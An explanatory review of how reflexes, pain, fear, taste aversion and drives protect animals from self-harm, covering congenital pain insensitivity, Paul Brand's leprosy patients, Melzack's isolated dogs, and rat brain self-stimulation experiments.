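# Addiction, self-injury and brain self-stimulation: can learning override inherited protection of the body?

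## What keeps an animal from damaging its own body?

Genes give animals reflexes, sensations and drives that steer them away from harm, called *inherited protections*. For example, a paw jerks back from a flame, a wound hurts, and a long fast drives the search for food. Animals also change their behaviour through individual experience, or *lifetime learning*, and reward drives much of that learning. What an individual has learned from reward appears to conflict with the inherited protections in drug addiction, in deliberate self-injury and in experiments where animals or patients press a lever to stimulate their own brains. The question is whether learning can override these protections, and if so whether it erases them, outweighs them or bypasses them. The answer also matters for artificial agents, which inherit no pain or hunger and have only the protective tendencies that training gives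 them.

The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with sensors to warn people who had lost feeling to leprosy or diabetes when heat or pressure could damage their skin. According to the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and continuing had an immediate benefit. When the designers added an electric shock, patients switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

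An animal with working nerves has several layers of protection against damaging its own body, from a reflex that acts within about a tenth of a second to drives that build up over hours. Most of these layers are partly inherited and partly learned.

### Reflex and pain

The withdrawal reflex is the fastest layer of protection. Nerve endings that respond to damage send a signal to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles that pull the limb away. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* reports that anaesthetised animals also show the reflex, so it doesn't require awareness. *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* (Thorell, Mahns and colleagues, 2024) timed the reflex in healthy volunteers by passing brief currents into the sole of the foot and recording from a muscle in the shin. The muscle responded after 91 milliseconds on average. Six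 volunteers who pressed a button as soon as they felt pain took about 259 milliseconds, including the time needed to move a finger.

The reflex and the pain had different thresholds, which suggests that the reflex is not simply the first stage of pain. Volunteers typically began to feel pain at 2 milliamps, but the muscle typically did not respond until 13.5. When a tight cuff round the ankle had blocked the fastest nerve fibres, the reflex disappeared even at double the current, while strong currents still hurt. People can evidently feel pain without any reflex, so the reflex is a poor measure of how much something hurts.

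Mammals inherit a reflex to pull away from pain, but it is crude at birth, and ordinary touch in infancy sets its direction. In *Developmental learning in a pain-related system* (2003), researchers at Lund University applied heat to the tails of rat pups and found that 64% of the tail movements went towards the heat. Between the tenth and the twenty-first day of life, the share of wrong movements fell below 10%. Numbing the tail during that period prevented the improvement. Much of the improvement still occurred when the researchers protected the tail from painful input but left its sense of touch intact, so the pups did not have to get hurt to improve. In adult rats, removing sensation made no difference.

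Pain has two parts that usually occur together: a sensation (where it is, how hot, how sharp) and an unpleasantness that makes the animal want it to stop. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) separated the two in mice. They silenced the cells that a pinprick had activated in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that plays a large part in emotional responses. The mice still detected painful stimuli and withdrew their paws, but they attended to the paw less and made less effort to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed longer.

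In people, too, the sensation of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness. Patients who receive morphine after a pain has started often report that it is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, and some lobotomised patients reported the same. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also describes the reverse case, a German stroke patient who could not feel heat or burning on one arm but became agitated when the arm got hot enough. He called the feeling clearly unpleasant but could not say what he was feeling.

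The essay argues that pain protects the body by being unpleasant. An animal deciding what to do has to weigh that unpleasantness, even if its current plan makes no allowance for it. A good enough reason can outweigh the unpleasantness, but reasoning can't remove it. The animal could dismiss a milder signal, as Brand's patients dismissed theirs. This is an argument about why pain evolved, and no experiment tests it directly, though the injuries of people born without pain give it some support.

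### Fear and taste aversion

Reflex and pain start when damage is close or already under way. Fear can start earlier, and some fears don't have to be learned. *The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews the evidence that a single chemical from fox droppings makes rats and mice freeze even though they have never met a fox. *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* notes that laboratory rodents also fear cats and snakes after generations without exposure to either.

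Other fears come from having been hurt. An animal is born with an aversion to being burned, but it has to learn that stoves burn. Psychologists usually study this kind of learning by sounding a tone before an electric shock. In a small laboratory chamber, one pairing can leave a rat afraid of the tone for the rest of its life. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* (Zambetti, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same thing happens when a rat forages in a larger space. Hungry rats left a nest to fetch food from an open arena. Some heard a tone and then got a shock to the neck. They fled to the nest, but on later days they ignored the tone and collected their food. Other rats got the shock together with a looming model owl and no tone. Most of these rats fled when they later heard the tone for the first time.

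The owl had apparently made the animals wary of anything sudden, rather than teaching them that tones precede shocks. If so, inherited fear protects animals in the wild more than the chamber experiments suggest, and learning from a single painful event protects them less.

Poison is harder to learn to avoid because the illness may come hours after the meal. Animals inherit a dislike of bitter tastes, which helps them avoid toxins, and they also learn from getting sick. In the 1950s John Garcia found that rats came to avoid sweet saccharin after exposure to gamma radiation. *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* summarises what later work found unusual about this learning in rats: one bout of illness is enough, the illness can follow the taste by several hours, a new taste acquires the aversion more easily than a familiar one, and the aversion attaches readily to the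 food's taste but not to its colour or shape. The animal has to learn which food to avoid, but it inherits a strong tendency to link illness with taste.

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, found a likely mechanism for linking a flavour to an illness that comes later. They gave mice grape Kool-Aid and made them ill half an hour later. Mice that were new to the drink avoided it two days later, while mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water. Recordings from the amygdala showed that cells that had responded to the new flavour went quiet after the mice drank, then fired again when the mice became ill.

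This protection is incomplete. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early trials of rat poison in which rats that had survived a poisoned bait refused that bait but readily ate the same poison in a different food, because they had learned to avoid the first food and not the poison itself.

### Hunger, thirst and sleep

Drives are the slowest layer. A small group of cells called AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, becomes more active the longer an animal goes without food. Stimulating these neurons makes an animal seek food and eat, and silencing them can lead to starvation, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. Their activity also appears to be unpleasant when the animal has nothing to eat.

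Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, cite experiments in which food-deprived rat pups did not seek food unless they had eaten while deprived before. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, which *Animal emotion* recounts, adult rats learned while well fed to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had previously eaten that food when hungry. So an animal inherits the drive but has to learn, at least in part, what satisfies it. Salt is an exception, because rats that run short of sodium for the first time seek salt without such learning.

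*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a person can die by refusing food or water, but not by refusing to sleep. Adenosine builds up in the brain during waking and gradually makes staying awake feel harder, until sleep brings its level back down. An animal seems to have little to learn here. People do learn to postpone sleep, for instance with coffee, which blocks the receptors that adenosine acts on.

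These protections also compete with one another, even without any learned motive. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) traced a pathway in mice through which pain signals suppress feeding. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Nitsan Goldstein, J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues studied brainstem cells that keep firing while pain lasts. Hunger, thirst and fear trigger the release of a signalling molecule that quiets these cells. An animal that ignores a wound in order to eat may therefore be acting on an inherited priority.

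### Reward, learned value and prediction error

*Reward* is the signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. Meeting a bodily need doesn't always produce it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that rats press a bar very little or not at all when it sends food straight into their stomachs; in one study they earned about 30% of their normal calories this way. They learn to press if they also get a sweet taste in the mouth. Reward and bodily benefit can therefore occur separately, although this rarely matters in nature because taste normally goes with nourishment.

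*Learned value* is an animal's stored estimate of how much reward a situation or action leads to. *Prediction error* is the reward the animal got minus the reward it expected, and this difference changes the estimate. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, mice learned that after one tone they could get a food pellet by poking their nose into the right port. At first the tone means nothing to a mouse, so the pellet is unexpected, the error is positive, and the tone's learned value rises. After many rounds the mouse expects the pellet, so the error is zero and the value stays the same. If the pellets stopped coming, the error would be negative and the value would fall.

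Learned value can also persist after the reward it was based on loses its appeal. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) discusses an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats dislike the sugar water by pairing it with illness. The rats kept pressing a lever that produced only the cue.

Pain should help correct overestimates of a reward. If someone accepts pain for a reward that does not arrive, the continuing pain should eventually outweigh the expected reward, and their estimate of the reward should fall. But a drug or electric current that acts directly on the brain's reward system can prevent this correction by supplying the reward signal every time, whatever is happening to the rest of the body.

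### Three kinds of override

Learned behaviour can get past a protection in three ways. A protection is *outweighed* when its signal is intact but a stronger motive overrides it. A person who holds still for a vaccination feels the needle, and someone who saws off a trapped hand to save their life presumably feels the pain. A protection is *weakened* when experience reduces the signal itself. Someone who was once sick after eating oysters will often stop finding them disgusting after eating them several times without trouble. A protection is *bypassed* when nothing triggers the signal. People chew their own cheeks after a numbing injection at the dentist, and the rats ate poison in a food they had no reason to avoid. Brand's patients got past their device's protection in two of these ways, by ignoring its warnings and then disconnecting its shocks.

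Protection that has been weakened, overridden or bypassed can look the same from the outside, because in each case the animal does the thing that harms it. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to present the harmful stimulus alone, with no reward for enduring it. If the animal recoils less than it did before the learning, experience has weakened the protection. If it recoils as strongly as before, the observer has to examine the harmful behaviour itself. If the animal flinches or hesitates during that behaviour, and gives up when the reward shrinks or the pain grows, it still has the protective signal and is acting against it. If it shows no sign of the signal during the behaviour but reacts normally at other times, something has bypassed the signal.

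The test is harder to apply in practice. Its result depends on which layer the observer measures. The mice that Corder and colleagues studied would have passed a test of paw withdrawal, a standard laboratory measure of pain, even though they had largely lost the motive to escape. A hungry animal that ignores a wound is also hard to classify. Its hunger prevails over the pain, as in outweighing, but does so partly by reducing the pain signal.

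A weak response does not show that the protection has gone for good, either. According to *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, an animal that stops fearing something that has proved harmless has learned to suppress the fear, and the old memory survives and competes with the new one. Rigoli similarly holds that experience can change the value of inherited rewards and punishments, even dramatically, but is unlikely to remove it altogether. To show that learning had erased a protection, researchers would have to stop the behaviour, wait, and find that the protection did not come back.

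## What happens when the inherited warning is missing?

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and their injuries indicate how much damage pain normally prevents. In one form of the condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (absence of sweating), a mutation in the NTRK1 gene stops the thinnest nerve fibres from developing. According to *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, people with this mutation can't feel pain or temperature, and their sweat glands have no nerve supply. They can still feel touch and pressure, as *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis (CIPA)* notes, so a child can feel an object against the skin without feeling that it is cutting.

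Children who cannot feel pain often begin to injure themselves seriously when their teeth come in. *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis* describes a five-year-old girl and her two-year-old brother who chewed their fingers and bit off the tips of their tongues once they had teeth. Their physician suggested extracting all their teeth, but their parents refused. Surgeons removed the baby teeth of Gabby Gingras, an American girl born in 2001, to stop her from breaking them. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* reports that she then broke her adult teeth and damaged her eyes so badly that she is legally blind.

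Older children who feel no pain can break a bone and carry on as usual. Ford and Wilkins described a boy in the 1930s who ran about and played for months after a rock broke a bone in his foot. Damage can also occur without an accident. A patient known as Miss C. did not shift her weight when she stood or turn over in her sleep, and her surgeon blamed the lack of pain for the damage to her knees, hips and spine. Healthy people make these small adjustments day and night, mostly without noticing the discomfort that prompts them.

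*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in earlier decades almost 20% of children with the NTRK1 form died before the age of three, and that survival has improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and close supervision. Missing pain can't account for all of these deaths, because these children don't sweat and can also die of overheating. Many also have intellectual disabilities, which may contribute to their injuries.

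*Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a case that is easier to interpret, a Turkish boy with a deletion in a different gene, SCN9A. His early development and nerve conduction were normal. At 15 months, hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without causing him pain. He later bit himself and knocked his head, and had several painless skull fractures.

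Paul Brand treated a girl called Tanya, whose case shows how reward can encourage self-injury when there is no pain to oppose it. As a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. She felt a tingling when she bit or burned herself, but it wasn't unpleasant, and she rather enjoyed it when this upset other people. She soon learned that her parents would give in if she just raised a finger to her teeth. By the age of eleven she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

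### Brief pain, faint pain and pain that doesn't matter

The Marsilis, an Italian family, lack only part of this protection. In 2018 Habib and colleagues linked their condition to a mutation in a single gene. The Marsilis feel pain when they are hurt, but it soon fades. They break bones and have scars, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain at all. Brief pain seems to be enough to make someone let go of a hot pan, but it is probably less effective at making them rest a broken ankle.

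Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels very little pain. She has two mutations affecting the body's own cannabis-like signalling molecules. When she had a hip replaced at 65, the joint had degenerated severely without hurting her. After the operation she rated her pain at zero out of ten every time but one. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning. As a child she broke her arm roller-skating and got no treatment until the bone had begun to heal at an odd angle.

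Cameron is nevertheless in much better shape in old age than Tanya was at eleven. Her wounds heal quickly, which must help. She may also feel less fear than most people, because researchers associate a common mutation in one of the same genes with low anxiety and forgetfulness. Someone with ordinary fear who felt equally little pain might get hurt less often.

In pain asymbolia, which usually follows brain damage, patients recognise a stimulus as painful but don't mind it. If the sensation alone were protective, they should be as safe as anyone else. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* claims that they maim and kill themselves, but it cites no case, so the claim deserves some caution. Brand met a woman in India who was in a similar state after a lobotomy for chronic pain. She told him the pain was "still agonizing," then added, "But I don't mind." Tanya could also tell from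 the tingling that something was happening to her finger, but the tingling gave her no reason to stop. Together with the mice that lost the unpleasantness of pain and stayed longer on painfully hot and cold floors, these cases suggest that unpleasantness provides most of the protection. They don't show how often people who feel pain without minding it injure themselves.

### Dogs that had little chance to get hurt

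An animal can have working pain nerves and still fail to protect itself. The psychologist Ronald Melzack reared two Scottish terriers, Sandy and Clipper, alone in cages from the age of four weeks to eight months. The cage edges were padded with sponge rubber, and the dogs had little opportunity to hurt themselves. Four other terriers grew up normally, one in a private home and three in the laboratory. *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954) describes what happened when he exposed all six dogs to painful things.

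In one test the dogs stood in a pen with a metal floor, half of which gave shocks. The normal dogs learned to stay off that half after an average of 4.3 shocks. Neither of the isolated dogs had learned this after 50. In another test, Melzack moved a toy car around the pen, and the car shocked any dog it touched. The normal dogs learned to avoid it after an average of two shocks. Clipper squealed at each of the first twelve but stayed where he was. He then began dashing away and rushing straight back into the car. He started to avoid it only after 30 shocks, but by the end he did so as precisely as a normal dog. Sandy showed no emotion for the first 15 shocks. From the 25th onwards he ran to a corner whenever the car moved and sat there tensely with his back to it.

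Both isolated dogs also walked into lighted matches. Each put its nose in the flame, pulled back a few inches, and walked forward into the flame again. They kept doing this every day for five days. The withdrawal reflex had apparently survived isolation, but the dogs weren't learning to stay away from the flame that had burned them.

Two dogs is a very small sample, but Melzack and T. H. Scott published a larger study in 1957. In *Cutaneous Sensory Mechanisms*, Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues later summarised the behaviour of ten isolated terriers. When an experimenter touched their noses with a flaming match, seven made no attempt to escape beyond a reflex, and three kept poking their noses into the flame to sniff it. But strong electric shocks threw all the dogs into wild, aimless excitement, which is hard to explain if they could not feel pain.

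Melzack and colleagues suggested that the dogs were confused. Everything outside the cage is equally new to an animal that has seen almost nothing, so a burn may not stand out. Some evidence from vision fits this idea. Two isolated beagles learned as easily as normal ones to run towards a lit area for food, but they had more trouble learning to choose a white card over a black one. However, the groups were small, and one of the three normally reared beagles suddenly became as excitable and error-prone as the isolated pair.

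An experiment on rats in Melzack's thesis supports the same conclusion. Rats had to learn which of two doors led to food, and some got a shock whenever they chose wrongly. Among those getting their first shocks, rats reared alone spent an average of 2,933 seconds on the problem, while rats reared in groups spent 691. Without shocks, both kinds of rat learned about equally well, so the shocks disrupted the isolated rats more. Isolation seems to have damaged their ability to use pain as a guide, whether or not it dulled the pain.

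The experiments can't show which missing experience caused the harm, because the isolated dogs had gone without company, exploration and most ordinary touch as well as injury. Rat pups need touch rather than pain to aim their withdrawal reflex, so the dogs may not have needed to get hurt either. Genes also matter. Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog*, cite two long-term studies in which some breeds withstood isolation better than others.

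Part of Sandy and Clipper's inherited protection had never developed, and Clipper acquired some of it late, after far more shocks than a normal dog needs. Neither dog had learned a motive that overrode its pain. This complicates the question of override, because an adult animal that walks into a flame may look as if it has learned such a motive.

### Paul Brand's artificial pain

Leprosy removes the sense of pain from people who grew up feeling it. The Leprosy Mission's *Is it possible to restore feeling to hands and feet* explains that the bacteria damage the nerves, so a patient may walk for miles with a sharp stone in a shoe or pick up a hot pan without realising. The resulting ulcers can lead to sepsis and amputation. Brand, who worked as a surgeon in India from the 1940s, argued that patients lost their fingers and toes entirely through infection of such injuries, not because the disease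 made flesh decay. The International Leprosy Association credits him with pioneering this idea, which meant the losses could be prevented.

Brand's sensor gloves and socks were meant to replace the missing warning signal, but patients ignored the warnings and switched off the shocks for as long as a dangerous task took. This suggests that unfelt injuries were not the whole problem. Brand reported what he saw over years of development, not the results of a trial, so there is no count of how many patients did this or how often.

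The patients turned the device back on, so they evidently still wanted protection in general, but not during the task that was putting them at risk.

Stronger shocks would not have helped, because the patient could disable the device. Suppose finishing a task is worth *b* to the patient now. Ignoring a warning has no immediate penalty, so a warning can work only if the patient gives enough weight to an injury that may appear days later. A shock adds an immediate penalty, *s*, and a patient who can't escape it should stop when *s* is greater than *b*. But if disabling the device takes only a small effort, *e*, the patient can do that instead of enduring the shock. The penalty for continuing is then the smaller of *s* and *e*. Doubling the shock doesn't change *e*, and it gives the patient more reason to disable the device.

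Pain is much harder to switch off than a pressure sensor. Someone with healthy nerves can take morphine, but can't suspend the pain in one hand for half a minute to move a hot pan. Pain also outlasts the event that caused it. A sprained ankle hurts at every step for days, so the person limps and the joint has time to heal. A pressure sensor responds only to the current load on the foot, so its threshold would have to fall after an injury to have the same effect.

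Brand's observations fit the argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that pain works because people can't dismiss it, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that the patients found the equipment a nuisance. They also don't show that every artificial signal must fail. A shock that patients couldn't disable might have worked if they had agreed to wear the device.

### Does knowing about the danger protect?

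Brand's patients knew that they could hurt themselves, and so do most adults who have never felt pain. Melzack's thesis cites a 1950 paper by McMurray, which studied only one person, as evidence that people without pain learn to avoid physical damage almost as well as everyone else. Melzack used this to argue against a theory that animals learn to avoid danger because avoiding it relieves pain. On that theory, people who feel no pain should never learn to avoid danger.

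Other cases are less encouraging. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had lost part of a finger and a toe. His mother brought him to hospital for untreated, infected wounds on his other toes. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 37-year-old woman who had broken bones in her legs several times and needed a new hip. These reports can't show how often self-care succeeds, because doctors write up the patients who get hurt and seldom meet those who manage well.

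These cases show how people make up for the missing signal. The 37-year-old went to hospital because she noticed swelling and a limp. Cameron notices her burns by their smell. Tanya's mother inspected her feet at the end of every day and often found a new wound. Seeing or smelling an injury can help people stop it from getting worse, but they usually notice it only after the damage has begun. Relying on sight and smell also takes attention that people need for other things.

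Even someone who knows about an injury may decide to ignore it. Brand once watched a leprosy patient tuck his crutches under his arm and run on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a line. The man arrived smiling, though the end of his leg bone had broken through the skin and small stones and twigs had jammed into the marrow. Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee.

Brand's clinic in Vellore also protected patients with specially fitted shoes. These required less of the patient, who had to put them on in the morning but didn't have to judge every step. In an article adapted from his book *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand recalls a retired orthopaedic surgeon from New Zealand who made shoes for people with leprosy. He would spend hours adjusting a single pair until the foot showed no more points of stress.

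## What did animals give up for electrical stimulation of the brain?

Rats with healthy nerves and an ordinary upbringing will cross an electrified floor, or ignore their only meal of the day, to send a small current into their own brains. Researchers call this behaviour *brain self-stimulation*. The current is rewarding but has no benefit to the body, so the behaviour shows how far reward alone can lead an animal to endure pain and hunger.

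### The misplaced electrode

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident in 1953 at McGill University in Montreal. He had little experience of brain surgery, so a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes. They were aiming for a part of the midbrain that helps control waking, but an X-ray showed that the electrode in Olds's first rat had ended up well forward of it (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). The exact site remains unknown because the rat died and the researchers could not recover its brain.

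Olds let the rat roam a large enclosure and stimulated its brain whenever it entered one corner. The rat kept coming back, although he had half expected it to stay away because researchers at Yale had recently found that cats learned to escape stimulation of some deep brain structures. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of the next tests. Olds moved the rat to a different corner within five minutes by giving a pulse for every step in that direction. Later he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped track with mash at the end of both arms. He stimulated its brain halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

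Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, used a small box with a large lever that switched on the current. A rat in such a box will sometimes press the lever by chance, so they compared how often it pressed with the current on and off. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, they divided each session into 30-second intervals and measured the share in which the rat pressed at least once. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75% to 92% of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6% to 21% when it did nothing. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats avoided the lever.

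In a maze experiment reported in Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, rats ran to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Some of Olds's colleagues had doubted that the current was a reward. They thought it might only make the rat excitable, or that each pulse might leave something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. The maze results make both explanations unlikely. The rats had learned where the reward was and went straight to it, and an itch from the last pulse could not explain their speed because they had received no stimulation since the day before.

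### Where the electrode sits

To find out how much of the brain produces this effect, Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes in an attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided stimulation at 11. The current had no effect on motivation at the other 29.

How often rats pressed a pedal for stimulation depended greatly on where the electrode was. Once the box was familiar, a rat that got nothing for pressing did so about five times an hour or less. With an electrode at the front of the forebrain it might press 200 times an hour, and in the front part of the hypothalamus between 400 and 1,100 times. Rates of about 5,000 an hour were common in the back of the hypothalamus, and they reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from 1965, centres the effect on the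 medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract that runs through the hypothalamus. Stimulation there produced the most pressing with the least current.

The electrode's site also determined whether the rats ever had enough. Olds gave one rat, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, unlimited access to the pedal for 48 hours. It pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed pressing at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access to the pedal for one hour or the whole day.

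The rat with the hypothalamic electrode could therefore postpone sleep but not go without it. Its long session shows little about hunger or pain, however, because Olds was measuring endurance and did not make the rat choose between the stimulation and anything else.

### Crossing an electrified grid

To test how much pain rats would accept for brain stimulation, Olds used a box with a pedal at each end and a metal grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal, but then had to cross the grid to get three more pulses at the other. The grid shocked its feet, and the experimenters raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Healthy, well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured for food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger. In *Pleasure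 Centers in the Brain*, a later article for general readers, he wrote that the rats had taken four times as much shock.

After a day without food, a rat is hungry but not close to starving. A rat close to starving might have crossed for food at much higher shock levels, so the experiment doesn't show that stimulation is generally a stronger motive than hunger.

The rats still felt pain, since every rat stopped once the shock was strong enough. This suggests that the stimulation mostly outweighed the pain, though it may also have dulled it a little. Olds concluded in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rewards tend to reduce sensitivity to pain, and each rat had given itself three pulses just before it stepped onto the grid. Shocking rats just after stimulation, with no pedal to run to, would separate the two effects.

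Rats will also work hard for the current. Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, describes rats that galloped uphill and jumped over hurdles to reach the lever. Olds reported that rats would press one pedal up to 100 times to gain access to a second pedal that stimulated their brains. More recently, rats have pressed for light that activates cells releasing dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in reward. Some rodents keep working for such stimulation despite punishment.

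### Choosing current over food

In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to press a lever for food. During that hour, the rats could instead press a second lever for brain stimulation. Ten rats had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle in the back of the hypothalamus, and four had electrodes in the septal area.

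All four septal rats and four of the ten hypothalamic rats ate enough to keep their weight. The other six hypothalamic rats spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, largely ignored the food, and starved. Routtenberg and Lindy examined the brains and found that the starving rats' electrodes lay extensively in the medial forebrain bundle, while those of the four hypothalamic rats that kept eating lay further to the side.

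Olds had estimated that a current of 50 microamperes excites cells across only about a millimetre of brain, so even this small difference in position could cause an electrode to miss many of the fibres that make stimulation so attractive. The rats had the same food, daily hour and opportunity to stimulate themselves, so the strength of the reward seems to have determined which of them starved.

Hunger can make the current more attractive as well as food, so an animal will not necessarily choose food as it gets hungrier. Olds tested rats at various levels of current, both after 24 hours without food and when they were full. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed 200% more when it was hungry, but at stronger currents it pressed equally fast in both conditions. Hunger had large effects at some sites in the back of the hypothalamus and in the forebrain, but no effect at other sites.

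Olds and a colleague, Margules, later stimulated part of the hypothalamus where current makes rats eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate in response to the current also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that depriving the rats of food often made them stimulate themselves much more. A starving rat at the lever may therefore be as hungry as it should be, with its hunger partly driving it to press a lever that gives it no food.

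Rats also preferred strong hypothalamic stimulation to water, even after a long period without anything to drink, in an experiment that Shizgal cites in *On the neural computation of utility*.

### Do rats press until they die?

Given a choice between food and brain stimulation, rats in one of Olds's experiments gave up food they needed, but they did not starve to death. They had 45 minutes a day to eat, just long enough for a meal that kept them healthy. Olds wrote in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that they "would have died of starvation but for the benign intervention of the experimenter." Some of them probably would have, because they showed little sign of returning to the food. But this is a prediction about particular rats with strong stimulation and very little time to eat. It does not establish the popular claim that a rat with a lever wired to its "pleasure centre" will press until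 it starves to death.

The shortage of time matters a great deal. A rat with only one hour a day to eat loses a whole day's food if it spends that hour at the stimulation lever. If food and stimulation are both available around the clock, a rat can spend nine-tenths of its time at the lever and still have more than two hours a day to eat. In 1964, Valenstein and Beer had already given rats continuous access to stimulation along with food, and the rats continued to feed themselves.

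Restricted feeding is also dangerous for rats without electrodes. In experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s, many food-deprived rats with access to an exercise wheel died. Running is a natural activity that these rats presumably found rewarding, but it used up energy they could not replace. Starvation beside a stimulation lever is an extreme case of a problem that other rewards can cause when feeding time is limited.

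*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) tested whether stimulating the medial forebrain bundle is harmful in itself. Researchers stimulated this tract on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the stimulation continued. The researchers argue that this refutes the old belief that such stimulation overrides the need to eat.

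That conclusion goes too far. The rats in the later experiment received the current whatever they did, so they never had to give up a meal to get it. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had to choose, and six starved because they spent their feeding time at the lever that delivered the current. The later experiment does show that a rat can eat and gain weight while current flows through this part of its brain. The danger in the earlier experiment therefore came mainly from what the rats did to get the current.

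Rats also do not always choose the strongest current they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that each delivered a pulse. One lever also raised the strength of the next pulse slightly, and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and held the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. One possible reason is that a stronger current spreads further and begins to excite cells whose activity is unpleasant. Olds had found that the rate of pressing dipped at certain currents when the stimulation was in the middle of the hypothalamus, where rewarding and punishing areas overlap.

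Results from rats don't always hold in other animals. Monkeys with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle also stimulate themselves intensely, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, but some preferred food when they had a choice. Human patients have also controlled their own stimulation, though in very different circumstances.

The popular claim is therefore partly right. Some rats will neglect food so much that they would probably die, if the electrode is in the right place, the current is strong, and eating means giving up stimulation during the only time food is available. Rats that can eat at any hour generally both eat and stimulate themselves.

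### How a current can be worth more than a meal

An animal choosing between returning to its nest and looking for food has to compare warmth and safety with a possible meal. To do this, its brain has to put them on a common scale of value. Shizgal argues that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle produces a signal on the same scale, so the brain compares the stimulation with food as if both were ordinary rewards.

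He and Kent Conover tested the idea by making rats choose between a sugar solution and stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. The rats chose sugar when the current was weak, even at some strengths they had worked vigorously for when no sugar was available. Once the current was strong enough, they chose it every time. In another experiment, rats chose between the current alone and the same current combined with sugar they liked as much as the current. Five of the six preferred the combination. The two rewards had added together, which would be hard to explain if the brain valued them on separate scales.

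An electric current can imitate a natural reward signal in the brain, even though it makes many nerve cells fire at once in a rhythm they would probably never produce on their own. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and his colleagues found evidence that the strength of the reward depends only on the total number of firings in a given period, so a hundred cells firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty cells firing fifty times each. The current can raise this total without reproducing any natural pattern. The same current would garble a signal about the taste of a food, which depends on which cells fire and when. In Shizgal's view, the rat learns that the lever delivers something valuable but cannot tell what it is.

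Food loses value as an animal eats, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. When Conover and Shizgal let large amounts of sugar solution collect in rats' guts, the solution became much less attractive, and some rats began to find it unpleasant. Stimulation lost much less value, or none. With Barbara Woodside, they also found that depleting rats of sodium made salt water far more valuable to them but did not change the value of stimulation.

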